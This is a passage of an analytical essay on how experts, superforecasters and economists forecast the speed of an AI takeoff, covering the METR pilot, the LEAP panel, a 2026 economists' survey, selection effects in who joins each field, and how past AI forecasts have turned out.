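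The groups disagreed far more about what would happen outside the laboratories. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. For every event, the experts' median was over 18% and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. According to METR, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects.

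The two groups could come to agree about a capabilities takeoff and still disagree about an impact takeoff. That would limit how much of their disagreement further evidence from AI companies could settle. A superforecaster might accept every measurement of faster research and still expect power stations, factories and governments to change at their usual pace.

The pilot did not test whether studying the question changes people's minds. Participants predicted what they would think if AI reached a milestone, and they may be wrong about how they would react. The sample was also small, and the median for the ten superforecasters depends on only the two middle forecasts. METR calls some of the medians fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

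### LEAP and its members

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public joined.

The institute wanted experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so it invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists and economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. Invitees could also recommend others. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. LEAP therefore collects considered opinions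 from busy people, but it doesn't require doubters to spend weeks reading.

Most experts declined or ignored the invitation. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists, excluding those recommended by colleagues, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The share was about 11% among policy researchers, 8.5% among computer scientists and economists, and 3.5% among people in industry. Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part.

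People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. The institute defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff at the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 0.4 times as likely to take part as others. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts do, the two distortions partly cancel.

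Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the panel matched the invitees on these and other traits. The main results hardly changed, which is reassuring but doesn't show that people with ties to effective altruism think like everyone else. Reweighting cut their share of the panel from 28% to 12%, so even if their forecasts had averaged ten percentage points higher than everyone else's, the panel's average would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

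### LEAP's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the survey closest to the subject of takeoff, conducted in November and December 2025. The survey was meant to explore the idea that AI will cause its own capabilities to explode by improving AI research. The published highlights mostly concern outward signs of such an explosion. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, about 40% more than in 2025. The median forecast for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 was 92 gigawatts among experts and 86 among superforecasters, a difference that chance could explain.

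The experts and superforecasters also predicted when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion, which might happen early if AI could do most skilled work. The experts' median was the end of 2032, and the superforecasters' was a year later. None of these forecasts has a fast takeoff transforming the world by 2030, but they don't rule out one starting around then. The experts and superforecasters gave very different reasons for similar numbers, and some attributed the data-centre boom to a financial bubble.

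The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the timelines survey of April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

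That survey also repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

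The same people answered both times, so new recruits with different opinions can't explain this narrowing. Superforecasters evidently can change their minds, and do so faster than experts. The change looks more like learning, although nine months of news about AI could explain it as well as anything the panelists did for LEAP. The public's average rose by only 0.07, so answering the surveys was probably not enough by itself to cause the change.

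Experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. A fast takeoff completed by then would probably count as level 10, so the panel as a whole considers one unlikely but far from impossible.

Compared with the earlier panels, LEAP shows little disagreement between experts and superforecasters:

| Panel | Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
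| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% (concerned group) | 0.12% (sceptics, mostly superforecasters) |
| METR pilot, 2025 | AI progress becomes three times faster before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Year in which most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | 2047 |
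| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The last row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shows that superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a serious accident or attack. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about extreme outcomes, which would fit the results of the METR pilot.

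The choice of experts probably matters too. The adversarial collaboration recruited people because they were worried, while LEAP invited people because they were prominent, so a reported disagreement between "experts" and superforecasters may largely reflect which experts the organisers invited. The table can't show how much of the change comes from recruitment, because the questions also differ from panel to panel and AI has advanced in the meantime.

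Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely statistically significant differences between LEAP's four groups of experts, who are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. However, with only 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, the share holding a given view would have to differ by about 16 percentage points between those two groups to be statistically significant. Many of the economists also study AI or attend conferences about it, so they may not represent their profession. Other economists have taken part in a separate study.

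### Forecasting what panelists will say

LEAP's most quotable result on rapid progress was partly a mistake. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, which is close to what many people mean by a fast takeoff. The institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

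Panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compared the error to confusing a candidate's predicted vote share with the chance of winning. A forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote in 2020 did not mean he had a 55% chance of becoming president.

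The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a panelist's own probability of rapid progress could be from the share of the panel she predicts will choose "rapid". In a version of that calculation, a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it if progress is slower. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36% of the panel, to choose "rapid". That is also her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

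It is also unclear which question panelists thought they were answering. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. Some answers may therefore be probabilities of rapid progress, and others predicted shares of the panel.

The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because votes can be counted, while a direct forecast might be impossible to score if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, defended the method but accepted that the wording needed to change. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected it to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, another author, argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other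 results.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no lower option. Murphy replied that "best match" covered slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Even so, a list that starts with substantial progress may lead people to treat that progress as the minimum.

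A forecast of what a panel will say depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that progress by 2030 is hard to classify, and that 70% of panelists with ties to effective altruism call it rapid, compared with 30% of the rest. If panelists with those ties make up 28% of the panel, about 41% of all members will choose "rapid". If they make up 14%, about 36% will. A well-informed forecaster should therefore predict a higher share for the first panel, even though the state of AI is the same. If doubters lose interest and leave before 2030, the forecast should be higher still.

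The 2026 question about AGI has a milder form of the same problem. Respondents were asked for a probability, which avoids the confusion between probabilities and vote shares, but the event is still a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists. The panel's membership will make little difference if AGI is unmistakable when it comes, but if it arrives gradually, a panel with many sceptics will recognise it later than a panel with few. The forecast of 2050 is therefore partly a forecast of how long the panel's sceptics will take to agree that AGI exists.

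### Superforecasters are selected too

Superforecasters have no careers in AI to protect, but the way they were selected may still bias them as a group. They qualified by accurately forecasting mostly geopolitical questions, usually ones resolved within a couple of years. Over such short periods, expecting little to change is often a good strategy. People inclined to expect dramatic change may therefore seldom have qualified, even if some of them would be better at forecasting an unprecedented event. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, did start from the assumption that the world changes slowly.

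Superforecasters who conclude that AI threatens humanity also have a reason to leave forecasting, since working on AI safety may seem more important than answering questions about elections. Suppose that 20 of 100 superforecasters come to expect a fast takeoff and half of them move to safety work. Believers then make up 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%, and the group appears to have weighed the arguments and mostly rejected them. If the ten who left join a panel as AI experts, they will also widen the apparent gap between experts and superforecasters.

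How often this happens is unknown, but several of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had strong public records of accuracy on short-term questions. To measure the effect, researchers would have to trace everyone who qualified as a superforecaster in the original tournaments, including those who have since changed careers, and ask them for their views on takeoff.

The panels may also share members, because their superforecasters all come from the same few tournaments and platforms. Agreement between superforecasters on two panels is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separately recruited groups would be. Almost all the superforecasters LEAP invited agreed to take part, but they were already people who enjoy making forecasts for modest pay. Doubters who think the whole subject is a waste of time are as likely to be missing from these panels as from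 the field of AI safety.

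## Economists and selection in the opposite direction

Economists have a reputation for doubting that AI will transform growth, and selection may be part of the reason. If those who come to expect a fast takeoff tend to leave the field or keep quiet, the profession will seem more sceptical than the people who trained in it are.

### Steady growth as a starting point

Economists usually begin a forecast with the historical record, which contains nothing like a takeoff. In a blog post giving reasons for scepticism about transformative AI, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang point out that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers. At 3%, income doubles in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires output to double in four years, or growth of about 19% a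 year.

Doubting takeoff because of the record of steady growth is partly a learning effect, since the record is relevant evidence. But the record can also act as a filter if economists treat steady growth as an assumption that serious colleagues share. Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics who works on growth theory and calls himself a "doomer", says his colleagues typically assume without discussion that AI will always be a normal technology, a tool in people's hands. In a comment on *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, a psychologist who spent four years in an economics department says that continuity in growth rates is one of the core assumptions economists cannot challenge if they want to publish in the best journals. Another commenter replied that this is a common and reductive view of economics, but neither offers data.

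Another economist, commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, thinks that training leaves economists with a worse grasp of AGI's possible consequences than random people have, because it teaches them to see capital as something that makes workers more productive and so creates more work for them. If the commenter is right, economists would be too sceptical about those consequences even if no believer ever left the profession.

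Models built for other purposes may also make economists seem more sceptical than they are. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey discusses a model designed to measure how much past growth came from automation. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on every task, whereas real firms would direct their research at the tasks holding back the rest. Coey suggests adding this targeted research to the model, along with AI that improves itself. He considers the model very reasonable for measuring the past, but unlikely to change an optimist's forecast without these additions. An economist could publish such a model and still think an intelligence explosion is possible, but readers would not learn that from the model.

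### Journals and reputations

In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Growiec describes trying to publish a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and the risk that AI causes human extinction. Audiences at conferences and seminars received it well, but editors rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. When an editor finally sent it out, the reviewers objected that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that nobody can measure how often superhuman AI has destroyed humanity, and that the paper's main argument doesn't depend on any particular probability.

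He gives two explanations. Journals prefer empirical studies, but AI changes so quickly that the data are out of date by the time anyone analyses them. He also suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors away. Only the first explanation applies to work on takeoff speed in general, since a paper on explosive growth need not mention extinction.

One paper's rejections are weak evidence, because good journals reject most of what they receive. A commenter reports getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and says papers on surviving a nuclear winter are even harder to publish. Growiec also names exceptions, including a National Bureau of Economic Research volume and a paper on AI's existential risk that Chad Jones of Stanford published in a leading journal. He attributes that paper's acceptance to Jones's reputation, which suggests that less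 famous economists face a higher barrier.

Even a modest bias among editors could greatly affect what outsiders read. Suppose that one growth economist in five wants to write about explosive growth, and that journals accept 10% of papers on it and 30% of papers that assume ordinary growth. If everyone submits one paper, only about 8% of the published papers will be about explosive growth. Growiec worries that outsiders will conclude from the journals that all economists think transformative AI will never arrive, which he says is clearly not the consensus. Journals also don't necessarily reflect how economists want research to be done. Andre and Falk (2021) found that a majority of economists disliked the profession's methodological norms.

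Concern for their reputations can also keep economists quiet outside the journals. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker urges them to accept the risk that colleagues will think they are cranks. Becker once held a pre-doctoral post in economics and now works on AI at METR. He quotes his colleague Tom Cunningham's view that AI has more than a 10% chance of surpassing humans at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who privately agree. He hopes for a "preference cascade", in which each economist who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

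### Leaving the profession

Becker also finds it remarkable that so many of the most influential people working on the economics of AI are more or less former academics. He names Cunningham, along with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu, who he thinks would otherwise have gone into academic economics. These examples show that some people choose this work over academic economics, but not how many do or whether they believed in a fast takeoff beforehand, since higher pay and better access to data could also attract people who doubt one.

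If 200 of 2,000 growth economists expected explosive growth and half of them left, the share of believers among those remaining would fall from 10% to 5.3%. The median forecast would hardly change, because it depends on people in the middle of the range. A survey that reports only medians could therefore fail to show this loss.

### The range of published forecasts

Economists who do publish on AI and growth disagree widely, partly because they assume different things about what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, produced one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of economic tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. In his calculation, about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and firms could profitably automate about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs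 on these tasks would fall by about 14%, so total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) would rise by roughly 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

This method adds up savings on existing tasks. It includes no feedback from AI to research, so larger inputs would produce a larger one-off gain but never explosive growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several mid-range estimates. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but only temporarily unless it also automates the production of ideas. Filippucci, Gal and Schief expect 0.25 to 0.6 points. In their model, parts of the economy that make little use of AI hold back overall productivity growth.

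At the top of the range, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) reviewed models in which growth feeds on itself. A simple version starts with machines that have replaced all human labour. Output is then

*Y* = *AK*

where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is the output from each unit of them. If people invest a share *s* of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA* − δ. With *s* at 25%, *A* at one third and δ at 5%, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. Doubling *A* raises growth to 11.7% and keeps it there. In an ordinary economy, the same improvement would raise growth only for a while, because a limited number of workers can make use of only so many machines.

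If *A* keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating. If the machines also do the research that raises *A*, a larger stock of machines improves technology faster, and better technology enlarges the stock faster. In some of these models, growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that output reaches infinity at a fixed date. Real economies would hit some limit first, but the models do not show when.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined possible limits on explosive growth, which they defined as a roughly tenfold acceleration in economic growth. These limits included regulation, physical constraints and the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

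The careers of these economists fit the selection story only loosely. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review at Epoch AI, a research institute outside academia, and Korinek divides his time between a university and Anthropic. But Trammell, who co-authored the 2026 study, is at Stanford. Their conclusions also conflict less than they appear to, because Acemoglu was forecasting ten years of realistic adoption, while the others asked what would follow if AI could do nearly everything. Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement about AI and growth is likewise about how capable AI will become rather than about economics.

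### The 2026 study

To test that claim, Karger and colleagues asked people about AI progress and its economic effects separately. They contacted 4,866 experts for a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Only 147, or 3%, completed it. After the researchers removed those who did not meet their criteria, 69 economists and 52 AI experts remained. The AI experts were 27 people from companies that develop or apply advanced AI and 25 from American think tanks and similar organisations. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Open Philanthropy funded it.

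Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, in scenarios like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants then forecast the American economy overall and in each scenario. The table gives average probabilities for the rapid scenario and median forecasts for everything else:

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
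|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Yearly growth in 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly growth in 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

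On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. They gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, which goes somewhat beyond the view that Becker says professors hold in private, because the rapid scenario includes physical tasks and has an earlier deadline. If progress is rapid, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% today to 55% in 2050, almost as large a drop as the AI experts expected.

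The economists expected much less growth. Their most common explanation was that new technologies take time to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Even with rapid AI progress, the typical economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years. The typical AI expert expected 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13 years. Neither forecast is close to a four-year doubling. Both could still be compatible with an intelligence explosion inside AI companies if its effects on the economy came slowly.

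How researchers ask about growth may affect the answer more than whom they ask. Anthropic's researchers applied an economic model to the American public's expectations of AI, and the median answer implied growth of 5.4% in 2030. Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth rate, displaying past growth beside the question, and the public gave 2.4% for the five years to 2030. The difference of three percentage points is larger than any gap between the groups' growth forecasts in the table.

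### Disagreement within each group

Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. For growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, and the economists' from 3% to 4.5%. Being an AI expert is therefore a weak predictor of someone's forecast. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 3.1% or less, which is below the economists' median.

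Some economists made forecasts well outside their profession's usual range. One saw a substantial chance of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050, whichever scenario came true by 2030, with 20% yearly growth as the best case and human catastrophe as the worst. Sixteen of 66 economists expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–29 if AI progress was rapid. Under the same scenario, their median forecast was that 47% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists. These 16 seem to have pictured a different economy, in which machines replace workers on a large scale.

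Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 to each individual's own uncertainty, 16% to disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario would happen. They conclude that Cunningham was wrong and that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

This conclusion is less secure for takeoff than for ordinary growth. The researchers acknowledge that two people can imagine "rapid" progress and have very different levels of AI in mind. The problem is worse for 2045–49, because the scenarios specify what AI can do only in 2030. If one economist expects superintelligence in 2035 and another expects progress to stop in 2031, they disagree about AI, but the method counts this as disagreement about economics. The analysis also capped growth at 10% a year, so it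 treated 10% and 30% as the same forecast. The cap prevents a few extreme answers from dominating the result, but people who expect explosive growth are the most likely to give such answers.

Other parts of the procedure probably made the groups look more alike. Before giving their probabilities, participants read that experts on LEAP had given an average of 22.3% for rapid progress, and showing everyone the same figure tends to draw their answers together. Those experts had been predicting the panel's votes, so the figure was not quite a probability. The researchers also think participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data. They asked experts to reconsider answers that looked inconsistent or unusual, including growth above 30% a year. The resulting revisions and the removal of some inconsistent answers lowered the economists' median for 2025–29 under rapid progress from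 3.5% to 3.3%.

### Who answered

Of the economists who took part, 59% were under 45 and 60% worked in Europe, compared with 36% and 41% of everyone invited. Only 10% had at least 10,000 citations, compared with 26% of those invited. The researchers had invited every living Nobel laureate in economics and other prominent economists, but only two from this group remained in the final sample.

Interest in the subject also affected who took part. Economists who work on AI made up 22% of those invited and 35% of participants, so they were about 1.9 times as likely to take part as other economists. Well-known economists were about a quarter as likely to take part as the rest.

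These differences probably made the sample more open to rapid growth than economists as a whole. When the researchers weighted the answers to match the invited economists' experience and region, the median growth forecast for 2045–49 under rapid progress fell from 4.0% to the 3.5% in the table. Senior and North American economists therefore seem to expect less growth than their younger and European colleagues. The weights did not adjust for fame or working on AI, so some of the bias may remain.

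The sample also misses some of the people who matter most for the selection argument. Participants had to have a doctorate in economics or a related field and work as economists. This excluded students who became convinced that takeoff was near and left before finishing a doctorate, although someone with a doctorate who had moved to an AI company could qualify, an example the researchers gave. Aschenbrenner and Besiroglu, two of the three people Becker names, pursued their interest in economics elsewhere without first starting an academic career in it.

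LEAP offers a partial check, because its members answered a shorter version of the survey in February and March 2026. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main study, perhaps because they answered later or were a different mix of people. Their growth forecasts were close to those in the main study. As in that study, economists forecast slower growth than AI experts, at 4% versus 6% for 2045–49 under rapid progress.

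### How strong is the selection?

Economists' forecasts of AI progress don't stand apart from other groups' forecasts, as they should if economics drove out people who expect dramatic change. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, between the superforecasters' 12.6% and the AI experts' 16.1%. They gave the lowest forecast for growth, but the superforecasters, who mostly have no career in economics to protect, were only half a point higher. Evidently people outside economics also believe that economies change slowly, although superforecasters may have qualified partly because they shared that belief.

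In one survey comparison, 24% of economists and 36% of AI experts expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–29 if AI progress was rapid. If both groups had come from one population and nobody had changed their mind, the odds formula implies that a believer's odds of going into AI rather than economics would have been about 1.8 times a doubter's. That is far below the ratio of 16 for Anthropic's staff and the public on Nobel-level discoveries, though the questions were very different. The samples are so small that chance alone could explain the gap between economists and AI experts. Expertise could also explain it, if economists know more about bottlenecks or AI experts know more about what the technology can do.

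The comparison also doesn't show how far economists differ from AI safety researchers, because it didn't include them. Staff at AI companies and think tanks may expect rapid progress for commercial or political reasons and have no particular interest in takeoff. Safety researchers would probably have given higher growth forecasts.

The study is good evidence that economists will consider rapid AI progress, but weak evidence about whether selection has removed those who expect explosive growth. The many economists who ignored the invitation may have been more sceptical than those who accepted, and the believers who left the field before qualifying would have been less sceptical. The size of each group is unknown.

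### Speaking up in 2026

Reputation may now be less of an obstacle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement. It warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Korinek was one of the organisers, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

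An economist who feared looking like a crank in 2024 could now point to a list of laureates. This is roughly the cascade that Becker wanted, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession punishes any mention of rapid change. But signatories only had to agree that a transformation may happen, not how probable it is, so people who give rapid progress a 14% chance and people who give it 80% could both sign.

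Acemoglu signed too. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu had called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless", and that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. He could sign and still expect little growth, since he was calling for AI that carries less risk and benefits workers. Signing a short statement also takes far less effort than completing an eight-hour survey. Sixteen laureates have now signed a statement that a rapid transformation is possible, but the 2026 sample includes only two well-known economists, so there is little evidence of how likely the profession's most prominent members think it is.

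## How the groups' past forecasts have turned out

Opinion surveys can show that two groups disagree, but not which group's views selection has skewed. Forecasts with known outcomes can help identify that group, if we assume that well-informed people in general would have judged AI progress correctly. If the groups disagree only because believers in rapid AI progress disproportionately enter AI safety, then safety researchers should have predicted too much progress and everyone else roughly the right amount. If they disagree only because believers leave economics and forecasting, then economists and superforecasters should have predicted too little progress and safety researchers roughly the right amount.

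Every group's forecasts may also have been wrong in the same direction. Selection between the groups can't explain that, because it only affects which group believers end up in.

Most of the people who made these forecasts never stated a view on takeoff, so their profession has to stand in for it.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

The table covers the persuasion tournament, ESPAI, LEAP and *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, automated research leads to superintelligence within three years.

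| Source and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Chance of the score AI went on to reach on MATH (competition mathematics) | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Reached |
| Tournament, 2022 | The same for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Reached |
| Tournament, 2022 | The same for QuALITY (understanding long texts) | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Reached |
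| Tournament, 2022 | Chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | July 2025 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Years until an even chance that AI solves a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | About 3 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) in mid-2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| LEAP, late 2025 | Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
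| LEAP, spring 2026 | Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave the tournament's four AI results an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. All four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one event, it was between 2 and 4 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which is only mild support for the experts. Multiplying the ratios for the four results would raise that figure to about 65, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

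The result still counts against the idea that AI specialists are enthusiasts who expect too much of their field. These experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were still too low.

In climate technology, experts were more optimistic than superforecasters and less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, as they would if optimists were more likely to enter each field. Progress in AI happened to be fast enough that the experts' higher forecasts were more accurate.

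Across the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that trends continue. Accuracy also had no clear relationship with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk. But many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so people worried about AI could still have been better at predicting its progress.

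An exchange from early 2022 allows a more direct comparison of believers and doubters. Paul Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, put the chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a fast one, put it above 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought it unlikely, and a single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Machine-learning researchers surveyed in ESPAI expected AI to solve major open problems in mathematics more than twenty years later than it did. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean,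 a language that lets computers check proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it had passed several checkers. The ESPAI respondents may have imagined AI working without a mathematician's help, but that hardly excuses such a large error.

They also seem to have been too cautious about a nearer milestone. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, they gave a 50% chance that AI could download and fine-tune an open-source language model by itself by 2028. By October 2026, AI agents in an Epoch AI experiment were running their own training experiments on language models, though they could not download one because they had no internet access.

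However, judging forecasts only by outcomes that are already known makes forecasters look too cautious. A predicted date turns out to be too late as soon as the milestone happens before it, but it can't turn out to be too early until the date has passed. A forecaster might correctly give each of many milestones an even chance of happening within 27 years, with the same chance in every year until it happens. About 7% of the milestones would happen in the first three years, and the forecasts for all of those would look too cautious.

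LEAP's questions about record scores have the same problem, because a record can only rise before the deadline. The tournament's benchmark questions are a fairer test because they asked about scores by a fixed year that has passed.

LEAP's coding result also depends on very few problems. According to a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the hard set contained 15. When the survey began, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 then solved five, only two of which no AI had solved before. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was therefore about three problems too low. However, a quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

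By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. By 8 May, three days before the survey closed, AI had passed the public's end-of-year forecast on the related question in the table and had nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts.

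### Forecasts that expected too much

I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in 1965 thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Respondents to the first ESPAI, in 2016, gave even odds that within about six years AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop assistant. No robot could do so by 2022.

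Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Few software companies were close to that by September.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. It overestimated how capable coding agents would be in mid-2025, and by the end of that year the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had moved its forecast for fully automated coding several years later. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by autumn 2026, several months ahead of the scenario. If that is right, the group became more cautious shortly before progress moved ahead of its original forecast.

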